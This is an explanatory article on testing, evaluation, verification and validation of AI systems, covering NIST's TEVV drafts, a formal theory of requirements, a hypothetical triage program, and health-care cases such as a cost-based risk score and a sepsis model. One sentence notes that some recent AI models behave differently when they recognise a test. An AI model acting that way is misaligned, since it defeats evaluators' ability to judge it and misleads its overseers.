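# Validation of AI systems in test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV): what it requires and how it differs from verification

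## What do testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean?

Validating an AI system means finding out whether it meets the needs of a specific use, among the people and in the setting where it is used. Engineers pair validation with verification, in which they check the system against the requirements its builders worked from. US standards bodies and defence agencies include both in test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a broad term that covers most ways of finding out whether an AI system works.

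The distinction between verification and validation is older than the current interest in AI. Software engineers had long known that a product can pass every check against its specification and still be useless to the customer because the specification was wrong. This mistake is easier to make with AI systems because organisations give them high-level tasks, such as summarising a case file or deciding who should see a doctor first. It is hard to write down in advance everything that a good result requires for such tasks. People also add to the confusion by using the four terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms.

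### How the terms relate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, now treats evaluation as the general concept in TEVV rather than as one of four steps. In its *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on TEVV, verification and validation are kinds of evaluation that differ in their goal, and testing is one of many methods for carrying out an evaluation.

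NIST defines evaluation as determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The result may be in numbers or words, but the evaluator has to define and document both the criteria and the method. Comparing software vendors against a list of a company's needs is evaluation, and so is checking an AI system against a published standard. A manager who tries a chatbot for an afternoon and likes it hasn't evaluated it, because they didn't define any criteria or method.

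NIST takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. Verification activities ensure "that the design and development outputs meet the input requirements". Validation activities ensure that products and services "meet the requirements for the specified application or intended use". This wording comes from ISO 9001, the standard that companies seek certification against. The family's vocabulary volume, ISO 9000 itself, has tighter definitions. It defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". It defines validation the same way, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application".

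Since the word "requirements" turns up in both definitions, they look more alike than they are. In verification the requirements come from a document that somebody gave the builders. In validation they come from the use. NIST draws the practical consequence: nobody can validate a system without knowing the use case, the context and what the organisation using it wants, whereas verification calls for no such insight into the user. A developer with a specification in hand can verify its product without leaving the office. (How a need turns into a written requirement, and what gets lost on the way, is a longer story.)

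Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, gave the best-known description of the difference between verification and validation in a 1984 article in *IEEE Software*. Verification answers the question "are we building the product right?" and validation answers "are we building the right product?" These questions are a little misleading for AI because both concern a product still under construction, and a system can stop being the right product years after release, when the patients, the staff or the work have changed.

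Not every standard has distinguished verification from validation as Boehm did. A 1990 glossary from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defined validation as evaluating a system, during or at the end of development, to determine whether it satisfies specified requirements. ISO would call that verification. A reader told that a supplier has "validated" a system therefore still has to find out what the supplier compared it with.

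Testing has the narrowest definition of the four. NIST uses the word only for a strictly specified procedure that other people can repeat and that measures one or more defined characteristics. Its examples are counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset a system answers as expected, and sending a system many queries at once to see how it performs under load. Interviewing users is not testing in this sense, but it can be part of an evaluation. NIST describes an evaluation that starts with interviews to learn what users need, then uses benchmarking, which scores a system on a standard set of tasks, to measure the system against those needs.

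Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. NIST considers it generally unachievable for large models, so people who verify AI systems rely heavily on samples of behaviour. They can often establish only that a system is likely to meet its specification, without the certainty of a proof.

### A triage program as an example

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, for its emergency department. When a patient arrives, a nurse types in the patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and the program marks the patient as urgent or able to wait. The contract requires that the program mark as urgent at least 95% of the truly urgent patients in an agreed set of past records, and that patient data stay on the hospital's servers.

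The supplier runs the program on the agreed set of 5,000 records, 400 of which doctors had labelled as urgent. The program marks 384 of those 400, or 96%. This is testing because the procedure is fixed, someone else could repeat it, and it produces a number. Testing does not determine whether that number is good enough.

Verification checks the program against the contract. Its accuracy of 96% exceeds the required 95%, so it meets the accuracy requirement. To check the data requirement, an engineer reads the code and the network settings and finds no way for records to leave the building. This inspection is not a test in NIST's sense, but it is still verification. The program has now met every requirement in its specification.

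The hospital bought the program to get the sickest people in the waiting room to a doctor sooner, not to sort old records. To validate it, hospital staff would need to give it to nurses to use on ordinary shifts, including Saturday nights, and compare how long urgent patients wait with and without it. They would also want to ask the nurses what they do when they disagree with the program, and to check how it handles kinds of patients who rarely appear in the old records.

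The program also marked as urgent 1,500 of the 4,600 non-urgent patients in the records, an error the contract did not cover. Only about one in five of its 1,884 urgent marks therefore belongs to a patient who needs a doctor quickly. Nurses who worked with those marks for a week would probably start to ignore them. The program would still have passed verification, but it would have a poor chance of passing validation.

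All of this is evaluation, and so is the comparison the hospital may have made between several suppliers' programs before it signed anything.

### Where the acronym comes from

TEVV combines two older terms. "Test and evaluation" is the US military's name for the trials a weapon or vehicle goes through before the armed services rely on it. "Verification and validation" developed alongside large software projects. In the early 1970s the US Army sponsored an independent verification and validation programme for Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system, and the practice was spreading by the end of the decade.

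The two pairs of terms came together in work on autonomous machines, which choose their actions without an operator directing each one. The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems called for verification and validation as well as test and evaluation. It is unclear who first used the combined acronym, but by 2015 the department's research community on autonomy had a TEVV working group, which published a strategy for investing in new methods. Part of the group's problem was that an autonomous system can encounter far more situations than any test range can stage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, applied the acronym to AI generally in its 2021 final report.

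NIST brought TEVV into civilian use with the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The first draft, from 2022, assigned TEVV to "operators and evaluators", a group ranging from professional auditors to expert end users. They were to judge performance against "both technical and socio-technical requirements", the latter concerning how people and the technology work together. CalypsoAI, an AI-testing company with an interest in the matter, objected that the draft left out independent TEVV.

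The final framework applied TEVV throughout a system's life. It also advised that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally not be the people who test and evaluate it. That advice treats the two old pairs of terms as separate jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 outline, where testing is one way to verify or validate something.

### Where the NIST documents stand

A "zero draft" is NIST's name for a proposed standard that it writes with public comment and then hands to a standards body. NIST released the outline for its TEVV zero draft in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September for use in the first full text. The finished text is to go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SC 42 is the subcommittee for AI standards that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI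 would have to propose the draft as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor, so the definitions could change again before they reach a standard.

On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed its TEVV zero draft as an outline. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, reported in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a 2026 slide presentation, that staff were working on concrete text. In May 2026, NIST announced a task group for the draft within its AI consortium, an association of outside organisations that work with the agency. The group's job is to provide tools for determining whether a system "meets its design requirements and is sufficient for its intended use". These two conditions correspond to verification and validation, respectively. In July, NIST published a companion zero draft, *Guidance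 and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which covers how developers should describe their models and datasets.

A week later, NIST released a second document, which is easy to mistake for the missing draft. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered NIST AI 200-2, is a draft report that sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, which Marks (2026) noted with approval in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. A year after the outline, NIST was still asking the public how the four terms should be defined and used, and it listed this first among the points on which it wanted input. Comments closed on 6 October 2026.

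A search for later news on NIST's website needs to cover "SI" as well as "AI", because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On 4 December 2026, NIST's general page on the subject, now titled *SI measurement and evaluation*, listed no newer TEVV document. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since the page still presented two programmes from 2024 as recent. NIST's latest draft on evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026), covers a different subject, the extra ability ("uplift") that people gain from an AI system's help.

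Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than two million public AI models, told NIST that AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV, and listed benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact among the other approaches. Much of that list fits under evaluation as NIST defines it. Exploratory testing, however, would hardly count as testing by NIST's definition, because the tester chooses each new probe based on the system's last answer and there may be no fixed procedure to repeat. That seems a real drawback of the definition, since many faults in AI systems are found this way.

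### Other things called validation

Machine learning engineers first meet the word "validation" in "validation set", where it has a different meaning. The supplier of the triage program might start with 50,000 old records. It trains the program on 40,000 of them and uses another 5,000, the validation set, to choose between versions of the program or to decide how alarming a case must look before the program marks it as urgent. The supplier keeps whichever version scores best on the validation set, so that score overstates how well the program performs, and the supplier holds back the last 5,000 records for the test. Choosing between versions is part of building the product and does not involve nurses or patients. NIST makes a similar point about "test data", which often refers just to inputs the model did not train on, and considers the overlap harmless as long as readers can tell which meaning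 is intended.

Data validation is a more limited, automatic check that each incoming record has the right form, with every field filled in, numbers where numbers belong, and values within a plausible range. In the emergency department, it would stop a pulse of 700 from reaching the classifier, but not a pulse of 70 that the nurse had entered for the wrong patient.

Measurement validity is the term most easily confused with validation, because evaluators need it to validate anything. It is the extent to which a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it, so it is a property of the measurement, not the system. Suppose the doctors had labelled those 400 records according to which patients the hospital admitted. On nights when the beds were full, some very sick people would have been sent home and labelled as able to wait. The figure of 96% would then partly reflect how many beds were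 free. Repeating the test would give 96% again, so the measurement would be reliable, meaning it gives the same result under the same conditions, but it would not accurately show who needed a doctor. NIST plans separate entries for validation, validity and reliability in its standard, and applies the last two to the evaluator's approach. The 2023 framework makes this distinction less clear by listing "valid and reliable" among the qualities of a trustworthy AI system.

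Banks use the term "model validation" for checks on the models they use to price loans and estimate losses, many of which are ordinary statistical models. In 2011 guidance, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, described it as work to check that models perform as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses. The term therefore covers both verification, which concerns the design objectives, and validation, which concerns the business uses. The regulators also included continued monitoring of the model in use. When a bank reports that it has validated a credit model, the word alone does not show how much of that work looked at the people applying for loans.

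## How does validation differ from verification?

The triage program could pass verification and still fail validation because the fault was in the hospital's contract, which set no limit on false alarms. To find such a fault, someone has to compare the contract with what the hospital wanted, then check whether the program achieves what the hospital wanted.

*A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) describes these comparisons in formal logic. Engineers still disagreed about whether verification and validation overlap, despite Boehm's two questions. Kannan and Salado, both systems engineers, wanted definitions exact enough to settle the matter by proof. Some of their proofs fail, but most of the definitions hold up well.

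### From goals to evidence

Their account starts with goals, which are whatever the stakeholders really want. In the emergency department, one goal is that nobody comes to harm while waiting. A need is a written statement of an outcome that would serve a goal, such as "urgent patients reach a doctor within ten minutes". Kannan and Salado treat the needs as a model of the goals, and like any model it can be wrong. (Getting people to say what they need is a craft of its own.)

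A requirement states only how the system must turn inputs into outputs, usually in the form "the system shall do this under these conditions". For example, "The program shall mark as urgent at least 95% of truly urgent patients" is a requirement. The ten-minute target isn't a requirement because it also depends on nurses, doctors and free beds. To get from the target to the requirement, somebody has to design the whole operation: who types in the pulse, who sees the program's mark, and what that person does next.

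A verification criterion specifies how to judge whether the system meets a requirement. Engineers need one because they could observe a system in countless ways. The hospital's criterion is a count over 5,000 agreed records. Running the program on those records is the verification activity, and the evidence is the result, 384 of 400.

Kannan and Salado distinguish what an engineer knows, which in their logic is always true, from what an engineer believes, which can be mistaken. After the test, the engineer knows the evidence. The engineer only believes that the program meets its requirements, that it serves the hospital's needs and that it keeps patients from harm, and each of these beliefs depends on the one before.

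### When are requirements valid?

Kannan and Salado call a set of requirements valid if it satisfies two conditions. Here Θ stands for the requirements, N for the needs, and B(...) for the belief that the system satisfies everything in a set. The sign ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means "entails", so the right side holds whenever the left side does.

- Sufficiency: B(Θ) ⊨ B(N). Anyone who believes that the system meets all the requirements must also believe that it meets all the needs.
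- Necessity: ¬B(Θ) ⊨ ¬B(N). Anyone who does not believe that the system meets all the requirements cannot believe that it meets all the needs.

The hospital's contract is not sufficient. A nurse could accept that the program catches 95% of urgent patients and keeps their data in the building, but still doubt that any patient will see a doctor sooner, given the 1,500 false alarms. A limit on false alarms would bring the contract closer to being sufficient.

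Necessity excludes requirements that are stricter than the needs. If a program that caught 93% of urgent patients would get them to a doctor in time, the 95% requirement is not necessary. Kannan and Salado judge necessity along an "implementation path", meaning a design that the organisation has already chosen. Otherwise the condition could look too demanding, since the hospital might also meet its target by hiring two more doctors and buying no program. Their formal definition of necessity is correct, but their general discussion describes it as the contrapositive of sufficiency, which would make the two conditions equivalent.

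The same two conditions connect every level. Taking only sufficiency, and writing K for knowledge, Φ for the criteria, Φₑ for the evidence and G for the goals, the full chain is:

K(Φₑ) ⊨ B(Φ) ⊨ B(Θ) ⊨ B(N) ⊨ B(G)

Verification uses evidence to check whether a system meets its requirements. Meeting the requirements shows that the system also meets the underlying needs and goals only if somebody derived the requirements correctly from the needs, and the needs from the goals.

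Engineers verify and validate requirements as well as products, which often causes confusion. At a symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguished these tasks. Verifying requirements means checking that they meet basic quality criteria, such as completeness, while validating them means checking that they represent what the customer needs. To validate the product, representative operators have to use it in a representative environment. A supplier who reports that "the requirements have been validated" may therefore not have built anything yet.

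### Valid systems, and when the two activities overlap

Kannan and Salado consider a system verified when every requirement has suitable criteria and confidence in each result reaches a threshold, which they leave unspecified. For validation, they call a system "proxy-valid" if there is enough evidence that it meets the stakeholders' stated needs when it works with the people and equipment around it. They call it valid if its outcomes satisfy the stakeholders' actual goals.

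The definition of a valid system concerns what happens in the world, whether or not anyone has measured it, and includes no threshold or evaluator. Checking a system against stated needs can therefore establish proxy-validity at most. The hospital might show that urgent patients now reach a doctor within ten minutes and still not know whether fewer of them come to harm.

A proxy-valid system can still be valid when the needs are invalid, although Kannan and Salado assert that it cannot. Suppose the hospital asks for ten minutes when twenty would keep everyone safe. The stated need is invalid by definition because it is stricter than necessary, but a program that meets it still serves the goal. The danger arises when the needs are insufficient, and even then a system might satisfy the goals by luck.

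Their theorems on when verification and validation overlap are more useful. If the requirements are sufficient for the needs, evidence that the system meets the requirements is also evidence that it meets the needs, so verification also serves as validation. If the requirements are necessary but not sufficient, passing them is not adequate evidence that the system meets the needs. A successful trial with patients would still be evidence that the system meets the requirements, since it could not have succeeded otherwise.

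Kannan and Salado conclude that verification activities are a subset of validation activities, provided that engineers derived the requirements correctly. In their summary, whether that condition holds is a matter of what people believe. A supplier who trusts the contract can regard a test on old records as validation, while a nurse who thinks the contract left out half the job will not. Repeating the test won't resolve their disagreement.

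### Four combinations

The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) illustrates the difference with a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar. If the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar, the function could pass verification because it computes the date correctly, but it would fail validation because the customer can't use it.

| | Meets the customer's need | Does not meet the customer's need |
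|---|---|---|
| **Meets the specification** | The function returns the right day for every Gregorian date, and a dental clinic books appointments with it. | The function returns the right day for every Gregorian date, but the customer needs Hebrew dates. |
| **Does not meet the specification** | The function wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, but the clinic never books more than a year ahead. | The function skips 29 February 2028, and the clinic loses a day of appointments. |

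A system can pass verification by meeting its written requirements and still fail validation because it doesn't meet the customer's needs. NASA's systems engineering handbook covers this problem in a box titled "Pass Verification but Fail Validation?" The project may then have to review its requirements, redesign the product or negotiate with the customer over what to accept, and some projects are cancelled. To prevent this, NASA recommends describing early on how people will operate the system and checking back with stakeholders often.

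The case of the clinic whose function gets 2100 wrong is harder to judge. In Kannan and Salado's terms, the requirement was not necessary for this customer, and the clinic would lose nothing by accepting the function. But the requirement may matter to the next customer, which could be a pension fund. Under NASA's procedure, this case would not normally arise, because a product must pass verification before it enters validation. That order makes sense for a spacecraft, but if a triage program scores 94% against a required 95%, a small supervised trial might show that the hospital had set the figure too high.

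### Where validation comes in a project

Engineers often draw a project as a letter V. The left side goes down from the requirements to the architecture and then the detailed design, with coding at the bottom. The right side goes up through the tests, where engineers check single units against the detailed design, combined parts against the architecture, and the whole system against the requirements. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) follows a common version that adds a level at the top right, acceptance testing, in which users confirm that the system does what they need. In that version, acceptance testing is validation and all the tests below it are verification.

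Validation should start early, although the drawing makes it look like the last step. A chart from INCOSE (2022) spreads validation questions over the life of a system, from "Do we have the right design?" before anyone builds it to "Do we still have the right system?" once it is in operation. NASA wants validation as early and as often as possible because late redesign costs more. Validation doesn't require a finished product. For example, a pilot in a cockpit mock-up can show whether the controls are readable in low light.

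The V also doesn't show that the same test can be verification for one team and validation for another. Kannan and Salado point out that a component exists to help the larger system meet its requirements, so engineers validate the component against those requirements. Suppose the hospital buys a patient-management system that includes the triage model. When the company that assembles the system tests it against the hospital's contract, it is verifying the whole system. The same test validates the triage model, whose makers worked from a narrower specification.

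The lower levels of the V-model don't fit AI systems well. NIST notes that methods based on breaking a system into parts, such as unit tests, are often hard to apply to AI. A trained model has no detailed design specifying what each part should do, so a unit test has little to check. NIST plans to include worked examples of the V-model for AI in its standard.

### What happens when needs contradict each other

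Kannan and Salado prove that no system can meet a contradictory set of needs, such as when one hospital manager wants the sickest patients to go first and another wants patients to go in order of arrival.

By their Theorem 6, any set of requirements counts as valid if the needs contradict each other. If the emergency department's needs did so, even "The program shall mark every third patient as urgent" would be a valid requirement.

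The proof uses the standard logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Believing the contradictory needs would therefore entail believing that the system meets any requirement, or B(N) ⊨ B(Θ). This is correct, but it only restates the necessity condition. Sufficiency requires the reverse, B(Θ) ⊨ B(N), which does not follow from the rule. Someone can believe that a program marks every third patient without also believing two incompatible things about the queue. The proof also includes checks for "traceability" and "completeness", neither of which appears in the definition of valid requirements.

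The failure is clearer under Kannan and Salado's own axioms. They assume that nobody believes both a statement and its negation, so B(N) is never true when the needs conflict. Any requirements that a person could consistently believe fulfilled are therefore insufficient. Dropping the axiom wouldn't save the theorem, because a consistent belief about the program still wouldn't entail a contradictory one about the queue. Under these definitions, no consistent set of requirements is valid when needs conflict, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

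There is an exception when the requirements also contradict each other. B(Θ) is then never true either, so both conditions hold because nothing can violate them. Contradictory requirements therefore count as valid for contradictory needs, which conflicts with another theorem stating that contradictory requirements are never valid. That theorem holds only if the needs are consistent, and the matching theorem about needs holds only if the goals are consistent. Kannan and Salado argue that sufficiency and necessity guarantee consistency, but in this case the two conditions don't. The simplest repair would be to add consistency to the definition as a third condition.

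Kannan and Salado's practical lesson from Theorem 6 holds even though the theorem needs correcting. Checking requirements against needs is not enough, because the needs may be wrong and someone has to check them first. The correction helps engineers, because if contradictory needs made every requirement valid, the contradiction would go unnoticed. Under the definitions as written, an honest attempt to show sufficiency would fail and expose the contradiction.

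Contradictions are usually less obvious than the one between the two managers. Kannan and Salado give the example of a customer who wants faster-than-light travel and wants the project finished within five years. These wishes conflict only because of the laws of physics. For an AI system, the conflict may come from the data. A hospital can reasonably ask for a program that misses no urgent patient and raises few false alarms, and discover only after training that age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature don't provide enough information to do both.

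### What changes with machine learning

All of this assumes that someone can write good requirements. That is easy for the calendar function, where one wrong date is a bug and nobody would accept 99% accuracy. Kästner points out that no comparable specification exists for a program that looks for cancer in medical images. Developers train a model on examples because they can't write down the rules. They expect some wrong answers, and a model that is right 90% of the time might be pretty good.

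Kästner concludes that judging a model's quality is "ultimately a validation question rather than a verification question". He compares training a model to writing requirements, since a learning algorithm infers general rules from data much as people who write requirements infer a general specification from interviews with users. On this view, the trained model is a sort of specification, and asking whether the training data were representative is like asking whether the interviewers spoke to the right people. Validating a model is harder, however, because hardly anyone can read a neural network the way a customer can read a draft specification and object to it.

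The system can still be verified even though no document gives the correct answer for every patient. The hospital's contract names a dataset, a metric and a threshold, which together form a specification that a supplier can meet or fail. Machine learning makes verification easy to perform but much less informative, because meeting this specification only requires a certain percentage on old records, which falls far short of what the hospital needs.

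One response is to write more requirements. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) argues that specifying and verifying requirements can do a lot to prevent unintended behaviour. The hospital could add a requirement that raising a patient's temperature from 39 to 41 degrees never changes the program's mark from "urgent" to "able to wait". An engineer can check this without waiting for a patient with a fever of 41, because it is about the program's inputs and outputs.

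NIST warns that evaluators cannot make every objective concrete enough to verify. "Summaries shall be helpful" is a likely example. NIST suggests leaving some concepts abstract and asking people about them in surveys, though this is somewhat less precise and reliable. A developer may therefore be able to gather evidence that a system meets a need without having a requirement to verify.

### What a held-out test score verifies

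A held-out test, run on records that the developers kept out of training, verifies that this version of the program marked 384 of the 400 urgent patients. This result satisfies the contract's accuracy clause, which covers only the agreed records.

A claim about future patients is less certain, even if they resemble the old ones in every way, because the 400 records are only a sample. The result is compatible with a true rate from about 93.6% to 97.5% (a 95% confidence interval). If the contract had required the program to catch 95% of future urgent patients, this test would not have been enough to verify that it met that requirement.

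Kannan and Salado's logic doesn't handle evidence of this kind well. They offer a proof that new evidence cannot lower confidence in a criterion if it is consistent with the old evidence. If the supplier tests 100 more urgent records and the program marks 90 of them, the new result is consistent with the old one because both can be true. But the combined rate falls to 474 of 500, or 94.8%, so confidence that the program reaches 95% should fall too. The proof avoids this problem only by assuming that the new evidence doesn't reduce "relevance" to the criterion, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kannan and Salado list partial evidence as a subject for future work.

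The mix of patients also matters. In the old records, 8% of patients were urgent, and about one in five of the program's urgent marks was right. At a second hospital where only 4% of patients were urgent, the headline figure would still be 96% if the program caught the same share of urgent patients and wrongly marked the same share of the others. But only about one in nine of its urgent marks would be right.

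The records don't show whether nurses look at the mark, whether they act on it, or whether anyone reaches a doctor sooner, so the score doesn't measure these things. A model can also score well after learning the wrong thing. *Machine Learning with Requirements* describes how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers who used children's chest scans as their healthy comparison group ended up with models that distinguished adults from children.

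A good score is still useful before validation begins. Kästner would test a cancer-detection model on stored data before evaluating the complete system in a clinical trial, to avoid exposing patients to a model that was poor from the start.

### How far can proof go?

A mathematical proof would remove the uncertainty of sampling because it covers every input that the specification allows. Covering every input is difficult for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of up to ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model and observe its outputs may have to try a number of inputs proportional to that total. Proof becomes feasible only if engineers can describe the permitted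 inputs with a compact rule and reason about them as a group.

Tools that examine the inside of a network can do better on smaller problems, such as the rule about temperature. Their developers enter them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest again compared the tools' speed and how well they scale.

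Proved results for language models are still very narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports one verified behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers a component the researchers built, not the mechanism the original model uses. It holds only for a declared set of inputs, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

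The outlook for ordinary software has changed much faster. Kästner's textbook describes formal verification as expensive and rare outside a few critical systems. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in constructing formal proofs. A separate proof checker rejects any incorrect proof, so nobody has to trust the model. Much of the code around an AI system, such as the part that keeps patient records inside the building, could become cheap to verify this way.

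Making software easier to prove correct would not improve its specification. A proof that a calendar function is correct for every Gregorian date does not help a customer who needed Hebrew dates. If engineers can prove more of their software correct, a growing share of the remaining failures will come from specifications that describe the wrong behavior.

### Does the distinction disappear if the contract is good enough?

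One could object that the hospital signed a bad contract. The contract could have required that urgent patients reach a doctor within ten minutes, with this hospital's nurses working ordinary shifts. Verifying the program against that contract would then be the same as validating it, and separate terms would be unnecessary. ISO's definitions of verification and validation give this objection some support, since both include the word "requirements".

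Kannan and Salado would partly agree, because under their theorem a check against valid requirements also serves as validation. But the new clause describes an outcome that depends on nurses, doctors and beds, so it is a need copied into a contract rather than a requirement as they define one. Checking it still takes a trial in the emergency department. The supplier would probably also hesitate to sign, since it has no control over how many doctors are on duty.

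Someone also has to judge whether the better contract is good enough, and comparing the program with the contract cannot settle that. The hospital could meet its ten-minute target by pulling doctors away from patients already in treatment. A further clause could forbid that, but someone would then have to ask what the longer contract had missed. Even a contract that was complete when it was signed can become outdated, for example when the hospital opens a children's ward.

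The objection is right that no activity is inherently verification or validation. The same trial can be the last test the supplier's contract requires and the hospital's first evidence that the program helps. Verification and validation differ in the claim that the evidence supports, and assessing the hospital's claim requires looking beyond the contract. The lawyer's advice is still sound, because nurses won't have to discover a need during a shift if the hospital has written it down before signing.

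## Why can a system that meets its specification still fail its users?

The triage program's contract set no limit on false alarms, which a careful reader could have noticed before anyone signed it. Real failures are often harder to foresee, and they have four main causes. The developer may have chosen a target that represents the wrong thing. The system may be deployed in a setting unlike the one where it performed well. People using the system may get much worse results than it achieves alone. And some recent AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

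### A target that stands for the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example of this software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

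The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of that patient's care in the following year. This prediction served as the measure of how much care the patient needed. Race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for enrolment, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

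Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They first compared the program's predictions with actual costs, and the program did well. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. A developer with the specification "predict next year's costs, equally well for both groups" could have used this evidence to verify the program.

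The researchers then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

This happened because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients may receive different treatment or trust their doctors less. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

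To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on a simple count of chronic illnesses, which only approximates need because it gives heart failure the same weight as high blood pressure, but the laboratory results showed a disparity in the same direction.

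In one experiment, the study's researchers trained three new programs, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The programs differed much less on ordinary measures of accuracy, so a developer comparing them on those measures would have had little warning of how much the specification's choice of target mattered.

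Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them 26.9%.

Cost was an understandable target, because insurers record it for everyone and the care programmes existed partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so an independent check would have repeated the developer's mistake. Measurement researchers would call this a problem of construct validity, because cost was a poor indicator of need. The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. Changing only the target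 reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### A setting unlike the one where it did well

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at one adopter, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested how well the model worked there and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). "External validation" in medicine means testing a predictive model on patients outside the group its developers used.

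The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

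At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It also raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It caught just 183 sepsis cases (7%) in which doctors had not already given antibiotics in good time. That figure probably mattered most to the hospital, because a hospital buys a warning system to learn something its doctors don't know yet.

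Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its objection had some merit, because the two sides had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and in his view had little meaning for patients. Part of the gap between the two results therefore came from how the target was defined, as in the case of health costs, rather than from the move to Michigan.

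The model also relied partly on the doctors' own actions. It used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a later evaluation in which the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 63% with only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

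Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model in the background at four health systems. They applied one definition of sepsis to all of them, which gives a better idea of how much the setting matters. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65, which would make a poor warning system, to 0.84, which is respectable. The model was the same at each site, but the patients were different, and so presumably were local habits of testing, treating and recording. Some of the difference in AUC may be statistical, since a hospital with many brief, minor emergency visits has more patients whom any model could rank as low risk.

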